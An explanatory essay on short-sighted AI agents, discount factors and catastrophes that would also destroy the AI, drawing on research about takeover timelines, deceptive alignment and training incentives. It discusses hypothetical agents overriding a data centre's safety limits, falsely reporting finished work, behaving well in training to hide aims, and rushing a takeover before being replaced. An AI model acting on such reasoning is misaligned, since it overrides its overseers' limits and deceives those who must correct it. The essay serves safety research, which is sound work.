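# Short-sighted AI agents and catastrophes that also destroy the AI

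## Rewards, episodes and the AI's dependence on people

A short-sighted, or myopic, AI agent is one whose decisions ignore or heavily discount whatever happens beyond a short horizon, such as the end of its current task. AI safety researchers study short horizons because they affect the risk of catastrophe, though it is not obvious whether they raise or lower it. Most accounts of an AI seizing power from people assume that it has a goal spanning years that power would help it achieve. An agent that cares only about the next hour has much less use for power. But the AI systems of 2026 depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so an AI that brought down human society would bring itself down too. An agent with plans for next year has a reason to avoid that, or at least to delay it until it no longer needs people, but a myopic agent does not.

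Destroying the people who keep it running looks like a mistake that a capable agent would not make. An agent might still do it if it wrongly believed it could manage alone, or if it valued destruction for its own sake. More oddly, a short-sighted agent might foresee the consequences perfectly well and do it anyway, because it gives no weight to consequences that come too late. The usual measure of "too late" comes from the way developers train these systems.

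### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and scoring. The agent (nowadays usually a language model with tools such as a command line or a web browser) observes its situation, takes an action, and repeats this as the situation changes. At some steps the training program issues a reward, which is a number. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug opens files, edits lines and runs the program. At the end, a script tests the code and records a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An episode is a stretch of activity whose actions share in the same reward, so this one runs from the bug report to the score.

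The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action it might take next, given what it has observed so far. In a language model, the policy is the neural network, with its billions of adjustable numbers. After some episodes, the training algorithm updates the policy. One common method has the agent attempt the same bug several times and compares the attempts. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt scored 0.75 above average and each failed one 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the network's numbers so that the actions in the two successful attempts become more probable, in proportion to that 0.75, and the actions in the other six become somewhat less probable. A pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as strongly as the edit that fixed the bug, and this effect averages out only over many episodes.

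The procedure does not require the agent to know that a reward exists, let alone to want it. The algorithm uses reward to determine which way to adjust the network. This does not settle what the resulting agent cares about, meaning the outcomes that its choices reliably steer towards.

### The return and the discount factor

Where rewards arrive at several points, the algorithm needs a rule for how much credit an action gets for a reward that comes much later. The standard rule adds up the rewards that follow the action and shrinks each one according to its delay:

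G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The sum G is the return. The developers choose the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is 0, only the present reward counts, and if γ is 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes in the episode.

Small differences in γ greatly change how much delayed rewards count. A reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps adds 10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.22 to the return at γ = 0.9, but 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.18 at γ = 0.99, nearly seven times as much. If the delay is 100 steps, the same reward adds about 0.0003 at γ = 0.9 and 3.66 at γ = 0.99. A steady reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. For an agent that really weighed outcomes this way, that total would be the value of the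 present and the future together, so the agent could lose no more than that by having no future.

A step might be one word of output, one command or one day of running a business, so a horizon of a hundred steps could be seconds or months. The return includes only rewards from within the episode. If the coding agent's fix passes the tests but crashes a customer's server the following week, the crash does not change the return, whatever the value of γ, unless somebody feeds it back into training.

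### Self-sufficient AI

Whether an AI has a future to lose in a catastrophe depends on what it needs from people. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defined a self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots to maintain that industry. To be self-sufficient, the AIs must be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition requires the machinery to be in place as well as the skill to run it. An AI capable of running a power station through robots does not qualify if people still run the power stations and nobody has built the robots.

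Nothing close to this exists. Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation* that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply a farm's yield, but the yield is zero if nobody operates them. The same is true of the electricity grid and chip production. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, estimates that graphics processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and describes killing everyone under such conditions as suicide for the AI. The power would presumably fail long before the processors wore out.

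Robots cannot yet replace the people an AI depends on. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. Output was doubling about every six months. Denain and Rivière also estimate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 human workers.

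Cotra expects AI's dependence on people to end fairly soon. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, put the chance of this by the end of 2026 at 2.5%.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, give estimates decades apart. Lee sees less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His doubts are mostly about robots' bodies. Human hands have a dense sense of touch and apply exactly the force a task needs, which current robots do badly. A human body also repairs itself and works for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is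 no use economically, however well it moves. Lee also points to pavement delivery robots, which worked and seemed useful when he wrote about them about six years earlier but are still not everywhere.

Lee also argues that better robots alone would not end the AI's dependence on people. For most jobs, the cheapest arrangement is a specialised machine that does 95 to 99% of the work and a person who does the rest, and that remaining work is scattered across the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

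Cotra replies that minds are probably the tighter bottleneck, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars, and that a good enough mind could do a lot with the robot bodies that factories already make. She expects developers to teach AI systems the unwritten knowledge by training them on the work of chip plants, which would be profitable because demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. She adds that a sufficiently general system could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She also leaves open the possibility that very capable systems could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee does not rule that out but thinks it might itself take decades.

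The disagreement is about how far intelligence can make up for poor hands and missing infrastructure, and the evidence since January concerns only the intelligence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. If intelligence is the bottleneck, the dates Cotra gave in January now look too late, if anything. But Lee had already granted that the cognitive abilities might arrive within ten years. He said he would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly while they became cheaper and easier to repair, and there is little evidence yet on cost or repair.

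The date matters less here than the length of the gap between when an AI could do enormous damage and when it could survive that damage. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees potential for an AI takeover within six to twelve months. If Christiano is even roughly right about what AI will be able to do, and Lee is right about robots, the gap could last for decades. Lee's scepticism is reassuring about an AI that means to replace humanity and carry on alone, but not about an agent that does not mind whether it survives.

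### Self-defeating harm

Self-defeating harm is damage to human society so large that it also stops the AI system from running anywhere. The end of a single copy doesn't count, because a copy stops when its task is done whether or not there is a catastrophe.

A catastrophe could destroy the AI without coming close to killing everyone. Cotra guesses in the *Asterisk* debate that tens of millions of people keep the present population of AI systems going. It would be enough to kill or scatter those people, or to break the power grid and the trade in chips for long enough. An AI that still needs human help is unlikely to cause extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes how he and two colleagues examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or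 climate change. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To kill the survivors, an AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, so the team concluded that an AI unable to operate without people would fail. It would shut down before killing everyone, but the event would still be about as bad as any that anyone has described, and it would clearly meet the definition.

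A failed takeover, in which an AI tries to gain control and people stop it and shut it down, resembles self-defeating harm, but the AI stops running because its attempt failed. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include a useful marker for a successful takeover, namely AI systems that operate under nobody's control and could withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy them or rein them in. An agent with long-term goals might sensibly gamble on reaching that point if the odds were good enough. It has no such reason to risk self-defeating harm, since it would stop running even if everything went to plan. The distinction is less clear if an AI defeats humanity in the belief that it can run the chip plants, and then finds that it can't. By the definition that counts as self-defeating harm, but it results from overconfidence, and a longer horizon would not have prevented it.

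A takeover can also leave the workforce alive. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could firmly control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra asks whether thousands of people might be enough, working alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take far more. The number matters to her because an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands of helpers could coerce them or find volunteers. The AI would keep its power supply in such a takeover. Dependence on human labour therefore does not rule out a takeover, but it gives a far-sighted AI a reason to keep enough people alive and working.

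A catastrophe could also happen by accident. A control system might misread a sensor and trip a power line, and the failure might spread across a continent. Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could come about by accident, but extinction is much harder to cause than a collapse that destroys the data centres, so his finding may not hold for smaller catastrophes. The remedy for such accidents is better engineering, and the AI's horizon makes little difference.

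Short-sightedness does play a part in a case that might look like an accident from outside. An agent might trade electricity for a utility and care only about its profit at the close of the day. One available trade is very profitable, but the agent's own forecast shows that it will wreck the grid next week. The agent makes the trade. It has no wish to wreck the grid, but it hasn't made an error either, because it saw the forecast and gave no weight to next week.

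## Different ways an agent can be short-sighted

Someone who saw only the wrecked grid could not tell why the trading agent had made the trade. The agent might have given no weight to next week, failed to foresee the damage, or expected its owners to replace it before then. Writers on AI call all three "myopic". The remedies differ, because a better forecast would stop an agent that had overlooked the damage but not one that gave it no weight.

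A smaller case makes the possibilities easier to compare. An agent manages a data centre, which is also the only place where it runs. Its task today is to finish a large computation by midnight, and it can do so only by overriding the safety limit on the cooling pumps. The strain will make the pumps fail in thirty days, and the data centre will then close for good. If the agent respects the limit, the computation finishes late and earns no reward. At least six conditions could lie behind a decision to override:

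- The agent's training ignored later consequences.
- The agent discounts delayed outcomes steeply.
- It cares about everything up to the end of the episode and nothing after it.
- It cares only about the action it is taking now.
- It cares about next month but does not foresee the failure.
- It has long-term aims but expects to be replaced soon, so today is its only chance.

### Myopic training and myopic cognition

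*MONA* (2025) describes myopic training as stopping the algorithm from counting the future value of a current action. The hope, which goes back at least to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is that an agent that maximises only the reward at the present step has no incentive to do something bad now for a later benefit. However, a person then has to judge each action well enough to make up for the missing information about its results, which limits the agent's scope for finding its own strategies.

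*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether short horizons could make AI safe, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which concerns how the trained agent makes decisions. According to the essay, myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

In the data-centre case, an agent whose training scored every task at midnight might have come to want each computation finished by midnight. It might equally have come to want as many computations finished as possible, whenever that happens. Both agents would have earned much the same scores in training, but the second would leave the pumps alone, because a closed data centre can't finish any computations. Training that ignored the next month never discouraged the override, but this does not settle what the agent will do.

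Training can also be less myopic than it looks. Suppose a supervisor scores each action immediately, based on its likely effects next year. Later events don't affect the score, but an agent that plans for next year will score well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes how repeated retraining can gradually produce the same result in recommender systems. A company might train its system to pick the single recommendation with the best long-term result, such as how much the user watches over the following month. The new version changes what happens in that month, so the company measures again and retrains. In a simple setting, after enough rounds, the system behaves as if it had been trained with full reinforcement learning over the long term. The paper suggests treating the longest horizon in the company's metrics as the system's effective horizon.

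Language models are a less obvious example. Their basic training scores them on predicting the next word, but *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) points out that the network's calculations at one word remain available when it predicts later words, so training also strengthens calculations that help only later. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although it hardly needs them to guess that the next word is "is". In informal experiments, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, blocked this effect in four small models and compared them with four ordinary ones. Blocking it made predictions worse, especially in the larger models. The researchers published no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that enforcing even this modest sort of myopia could substantially worsen the predictions of larger models.

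### Discounting, cut-offs and single actions

Suppose now that the agent's own values are short-sighted. It can earn a reward of 1 tonight by overriding the limit, or 1 a day from day 30 onwards if the data centre survives. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the agent values the later rewards at 0.9³⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.42, so it overrides the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values them at about 74 and leaves the pumps alone. The agent overrides the limit if its discount factor is below about 0.92.

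An agent with a hard cut-off at midnight also overrides. Tripling the later rewards would raise the steep discounter's 0.42 to 1.27 and change its decision. No increase would change the decision of the agent with the cut-off, because it multiplies those rewards by zero. However, it gives full weight to everything before the cut-off, so it would protect the pumps if its episode lasted sixty days.

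An agent that cares only about its current action may not override the limit at all. If the reward arrives at midnight, several steps after the override, the override itself gains the agent nothing. It overrides only if that step brings an immediate reward, for example from a supervisor who scores visible progress. General descriptions of myopia often do not distinguish this from the midnight cut-off. The LessWrong entry on myopia, by Dakara and abramdemski, describes the most extreme form as considering only immediate rewards, and a perfectly myopic AI as one that optimises only for the current query or task. These descriptions are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer, but not for an agent whose task takes a thousand steps.

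Researchers have tried to measure how steeply language models discount future rewards by having them choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) used a standard 27-question test and found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. Human choices are usually modelled with the formula V = r/(1 + kt), where V is the present value of a reward r that arrives after t days, and k measures impatience. For people, k is about 0.013, so a reward loses half its value when it is delayed by 77 days. The models' k was below 0.005, so the delay would have to be more than 200 days for a reward to lose half its value.

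These numbers probably don't describe the model's own horizon. Somebody who discounts in the ordinary way chooses to wait less often as the delay grows and more often as the extra payment grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted models' choices against delay and extra payment, and found no such pattern in most of the models. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a model wrote that it had no use for money and had based its impatient answers on how people usually choose. This explanation is plausible, though a model's account of its own workings may be no more reliable than its choices. An agent that imitates human impatience about money could still be entirely patient, or entirely indifferent, about what happens to its data centre.

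A cut-off needs a separate test, because an agent can value a distant payment highly and still see that it will arrive too late. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the researchers set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, largely depending on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose coherently at least 95% of the time. Capable models can therefore respect a stated cut-off, but the test does not show whether they have one of their own when nobody states one.

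### The button environment

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a toy environment to show why it is unsafe to rely on a hard cut-off to prevent deceptive alignment, an especially worrying kind of deception. In deceptive alignment, an AI with aims that its developers would reject behaves well during training so that they leave those aims intact and deploy it. A hard cut-off seems to protect against this because the deception means giving up reward now for something later, which an agent that cares only about the present episode should never do.

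In each episode the agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing adds 1 to the reward in the present episode and subtracts 10 in the next. The agent wants only its reward in the present episode, which depends on its own choice and on what its predecessor did:

| | Predecessor did not press | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | 1 | −9 |
| Agent does not press | 0 | −10 |

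Pressing the button is better by 1 whatever the predecessor did, so the agent appears bound to press. Not pressing represents deception here, because it gives up present reward for later reward. A developer who wants to rule out deception therefore wants an agent that reliably presses.

But the predecessor was a near copy of the agent, with the same choice and the same way of reasoning. The agent might conclude that its predecessor must have chosen whatever it chooses now, so it will get −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. It then refrains because that is better for it in its own episode, even though it doesn't care about its successor at all. Treating one's own choice as settling what similar reasoners choose is known as superrationality.

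The obvious objection is that the agent cannot change what its predecessor has already done. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, the agent should therefore press. The essay considers deliberately building agents with such a "dumb decision theory", but warns that a causal agent would have reason to modify itself, since superrational agents do better in many such situations. A commenter on the essay argues that current training methods already favour pressing, at least if training includes similar situations. An agent that refrains earns 1 less than one that presses in the same position, so the update weakens the habit of refraining. This is a good argument about behaviour during training, but it is weaker for an agent in use, which may receive no further updates.

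A short-sighted agent can also refrain because it is unsure where it is in time. Suppose that pressing takes 10 from every agent acting after step 1,000, and that the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks the probability that it is past step 1,000 is p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p on average, so it refrains whenever p is above 10%. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use faces a similar choice, and may behave deceptively because the benefit it would get if it were already in use outweighs the loss. The same commenter thought that training would do little or nothing to discourage this.

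In the essay's strangest example, an agent chooses between two buttons. One ends the environment and gives the agent 1, while the other takes 1 from the agent and gives its predecessor 10. A selfish agent would press the first, unless it suspects that it exists only in a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it come into being. Then it might defer to its predecessor so that it gets to exist. By the same reasoning, an AI in use might serve the aims of earlier versions of itself. This seems much less likely than the other two routes, because the AI would have to take a rather exotic possibility seriously.

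A time limit also doesn't determine what the agent wants within that limit. An agent could care only about the present episode and still value not pressing the button for its own sake. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, but says such goals are unlikely to matter in practice. Much deception also brings rewards quickly. An agent that wants today's reward can falsely report at midnight that the computation has finished.

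### The horizon effect

Early chess programs aimed to win the whole game, but they were short-sighted because they could examine only a few moves ahead. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Hans Berliner (1973) called the resulting errors the horizon effect. A typical program searched sequences of moves to a fixed depth, perhaps three (White, Black, White), then followed any remaining captures to their end to avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange. It scored the final positions largely by counting pieces.

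*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example in which a program plays White and Black's pawns are about to trap its bishop. If the bishop retreats, a black pawn advances and cuts off its escape, and the program's search finds that the bishop will be lost. The program instead pushes a pawn to attack a knight. Black takes the pawn, White retreats the bishop, and those three moves reach the search's depth limit. Black can still trap the bishop by advancing the other pawn, but beyond that limit the program considers only captures, so it calculates that White loses only a pawn.

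On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to push the loss past the end of its search again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a comfortable lead into a hopeless position. One existing remedy was to check the chosen line two moves deeper, which exposed threats that took one move to carry out but not longer ones. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon was not an adequate cure, because wherever the search stops, the program will prefer lines in which the losses come just after that point.

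He also described the opposite error, in which a program takes an advantage too early. In one position White can push a pawn towards promotion at once, but Black can then stop it by giving up a knight. A slower manoeuvre with the bishop would secure a new queen, but the program does not search that far ahead, so it pushes the pawn and takes the smaller gain. An AI with long-term aims could make the same mistake and move against people before it was ready.

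In chess, at least, deeper search has made these blunders rare. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) wanted to show readers a modern engine falling into one of the traps that caught programs in the early 1980s, but the engine won easily even when he limited it to a thousandth of a second per move.

Language-model agents can make a similar mistake. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts, where some first steps looked promising but led nowhere useful. When the model chose each step by how good it looked at the time, it often took these misleading steps, and keeping several paths open helped little. Simulating where each step would lead made it take them much less often. When the researchers forced the right first step, all the methods did equally well, so most of the lost performance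 came from choosing the wrong first step. The model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the best current agents probably make such mistakes much less often.

An agent can also foresee the future without caring about it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a language model whose only task is to predict the next move in a recorded chess game benefits from working out the likely replies several moves ahead. The model doesn't need to value anything beyond its current prediction to do this. Greater capability should therefore save the data centre only from an agent that would have damaged it because it failed to foresee the harm.

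### Agents that expect to be replaced

An agent with long-term aims and an accurate forecast can still override the limit. Suppose tonight's computation would advance its aims and its developers will replace it next week. The data centre's closure three weeks later would not set back the agent's aims, unless its successor would have used the data centre to pursue them.

*Can the AI afford to wait?* explains why an AI planning to seize power might feel pressure to act soon. Further training could change its goal, or its developers could correct it or replace it with a better model. Waiting makes sense only while its chances of success improve quickly enough to make up for the risk of losing its goal or its opportunity. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a newly trained model that knows a modified version of itself is coming and suspects that a competitor's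 model is coming too. If it expects none of these later systems to share its values, it may prefer a poor chance of success now to no chance later. It has more reason to wait if it expects them to share some of its values.

Both essays describe this as partly good news, since a rushed attempt by a weaker AI would be easier to defeat and would serve as a warning. But the argument assumes an agent that holds firmly to its present goal and reasons well about timing. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* doubts that an AI would worry much about changes to its goal. Another expects the first systems capable of a takeover to vary, with some acting too early and others waiting too long. A third points out that an AI with little time left could bargain with people, or publish arguments for its values that would outlast it. These options look better than a takeover that will probably fail,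 so an AI that is running out of time would not necessarily attempt one.

### Telling the agents apart

The override looks the same whatever lies behind it. To find the cause, a tester would have to change the circumstances and see when the agent stops:

| Change to the data-centre case | Agent that should stop overriding the limit |
|---|---|
| The rewards after day 30 become three times as large | The steep discounter, at a discount factor of 0.9 per day |
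| The episode lasts sixty days instead of ending at midnight | The agent with a cut-off at the end of the episode |
| The reward comes at midnight instead of at the moment of the override | The agent that cares only about its current action |
| The agent receives a reliable forecast of the pump failure | The agent that failed to foresee it |
| The developers credibly promise to keep the agent unchanged for years | The agent that expected to be replaced |

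Myopic training has no row because it does not determine the agent's motives. The developers can tell from their own records whether the training was myopic, but they would still need the tests to find out what kind of agent it produced.

Real results would be less clear-cut than the table. An agent that thinks it has some chance of avoiding replacement will also respond to larger rewards. An agent that learned to care about what happens before midnight, rather than before the end of the episode, will ignore a longer episode. Changing the order of two options was enough to change Qwen3-4B's choices, so a tester would need to repeat each test in several forms.

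The hardest agent to identify is one that has long-term aims and recognises the test. It might leave the pumps alone to win its developers' trust, and pass for an agent that values the data centre. Evidence from inside the network would be harder to fake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the parts of Qwen3-4B that carry its preference between sooner and later outcomes. Altering the activity there multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. So far they have tested the method on one small model, mostly with choices about money, and nobody has shown that it can expose an agent that is hiding its aims.

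## How training sets an agent's horizon

An agent that recognises a test can hide its aims, but its developers can still examine how they trained it. Working out how far ahead the training encourages the agent to plan is difficult, because what developers call an episode may not be the period over which training rewards the agent's results.

### Two meanings of "episode"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. An intuitive episode is any natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers choose to reward at its end. An incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training punishes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything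 after that period.

The incentivized episode cannot be longer than the whole training run. If developers train a model from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update could depend on anything that happened in August. It may be far shorter, but the developers can't assume that it matches the period they call an episode.

Carlsmith illustrates the gap with an agent that makes one choice a day, similar to the prisoner's dilemma. It can defect by taking a reward of 1 for itself, or cooperate by giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Over a hundred days, constant defection earns 100 and constant cooperation earns 990. If training pushes the agent towards cooperation, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, even if the developers call each day an episode.

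This setup has the same structure as the button environment, with a gift in place of a penalty. The question now is which behaviour the training algorithm strengthens, rather than how a finished agent would reason about its predecessor. For the simplest algorithms, a short calculation gives the answer.

### What the update leaves out

The method described earlier, which compares eight attempts at fixing a bug, belongs to a family of algorithms known as policy gradients. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the network after an action as follows:

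Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and α for a small step size. π(a | o) is the policy's probability of taking action a after observation o, and ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more probable. A positive return G makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

G is the only part of the formula that depends on what the action led to. If G counts only rewards received before midnight, training equally reinforces two actions that earn the same reward by then, even if one of them causes the data centre to close a month later.

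In the daily game, today's return includes any gift from yesterday. A day that starts with a gift of 10 goes much better than the agent expected, so the update strongly reinforces whatever it does that day. Agents that often cooperate also receive gifts more often. Carlsmith had gathered from reinforcement learning researchers that simple policy gradients learn to defect, but he wondered whether this effect might favour cooperation, at least initially.

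In the simplest case the effect cancels out. Suppose that the agent cooperates with probability p and that θ is a single number, the log-odds of cooperating. When the agent cooperates, the update raises θ by the return times (1 − p). When it defects, the update lowers θ by the return times p. (Both are also multiplied by α.) The gift arrives whichever action the agent takes today, so its average effect is

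p × 10(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 10p = 0

The agent receives the reward of 1 only when it defects, so the reward's average effect is −p(1 − p), which always pushes towards defection. A gift makes single updates larger and noisier but favours neither action. The same calculation supports the commenter who thought training would favour pressing the button, since the predecessor's penalty also arrives whichever action the agent takes.

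All this depends on each day having its own return. If the developers added the next day's reward to the return, discounted by γ, cooperating would bring 10γ and defecting would bring 1, so training would favour cooperation at any γ above 0.1.

Some researchers now extend the return in this way on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes training agents over several consecutive attempts at a task, with one discount factor for steps within an attempt and another for delays between attempts. *MAGE* (2026) uses a similar pair. If the factor between attempts were 0.6, a move that lost the first attempt but revealed how to win a reward of 1 in the third would receive credit of 0.6² = 0.36. Both papers call each attempt an episode, but the incentivized episode is the whole series of attempts.

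### Agents that play against their own past

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether algorithms that should ignore the future actually do. Their concern was recommender systems. A system scored on predicting what users will click can raise its score by learning to predict them better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Developers might rely on short-sighted training to prevent the system from changing its users, and the researchers wanted a test simple enough to show when this fails.

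Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the present step by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 a step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set γ to 0, so only the present reward should count and the agent should defect. Cooperation is, unusually, the failure here, because it means the training has rewarded the agent for investing in its future.

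The agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. Plain REINFORCE passed the test, producing almost no sustained cooperation, as expected from the calculation above.

Q-learning sometimes failed. This algorithm keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward each action brings. In this experiment, it chose at random a tenth of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. With γ at 0, each estimate was the average of the immediate rewards that had followed the action. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would settle on defecting.

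But they are not equally common, because an agent that favours an action has usually just taken it. The agent mostly earns 0 while it keeps cooperating and −1/2 while it keeps defecting. A random defection after a run of cooperation earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. If that estimate rises above the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2 once, then −1/2 each time until the estimate drops back. The two estimates can therefore stay almost equal, with the agent cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

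This happened in 10 of 30 runs, where both estimates hovered around −0.07. In the other 20, the agent learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But it depended on a special start, in which they gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting twice and earning −1/2, and set the environment as if it had just cooperated. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often γ = 0 would fail to produce such behaviour in practice.

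Failures happened more easily when the researchers added population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained with γ = 0, and copying depended only on the reward at the last step of each interval. Even so, learners in large populations with short intervals often cooperated. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

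One reason the learners cooperate is that copying happens after several steps, by which time a learner that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier choices. This cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that copying also exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is being rewarded for it. The payoffs make this plausible. A lone defector among cooperators gets 1/2 once, and the program copies it. From the next step, the defector gets −1/2 while the cooperators get 0, so it soon ranks among the worst and the program overwrites it.

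To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the copying with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. Earlier results with Q-learning, which has no outer layer, had shown that the correlation could be enough to produce cooperation.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best guess was always 0. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them stopped the other from varying at the next step, which made it easy to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training often did.

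### Context swapping

The researchers' remedy was context swapping. They ran one copy of the environment per learner and moved every learner to a different copy at each step. Cooperating then benefits the competitor that arrives next, which lowers the cooperator's own ranking. In the Q-learning experiment, swapping eliminated mostly cooperative runs. With population-based training, it reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, although ten learners with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

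It did not work in a more realistic setting, a news site that Krueger and colleagues simulated with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up the whole audience. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less below that. Less accurate recommenders apparently could not improve their results by changing their audience.

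When the researchers combined context swapping with population-based training, it had no significant effect on this drift. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. They attribute this to the copies of the audience growing apart, so that the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another. Swapping seems to require environments that stay similar, which seriously limits its use for any agent whose actions have lasting effects on the world.

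Selecting among trained agents or training methods could have similar effects. Carlsmith imagines developers who train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to improve its chances in the last would have an advantage. Researchers who try several training methods and keep whichever works best also select, though weakly. Carlsmith thinks this usually matters much less than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the network. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how agents might come to care about more than the present episode, leaves open whether this kind of selection is strong enough to matter.

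No one seems to have replicated these experiments by training a language model. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) raises the possibility that a model trained only to predict the next word could sacrifice accuracy now to make later text more predictable, if it had learned to cooperate with future copies of itself. The paper does not test this conjecture.

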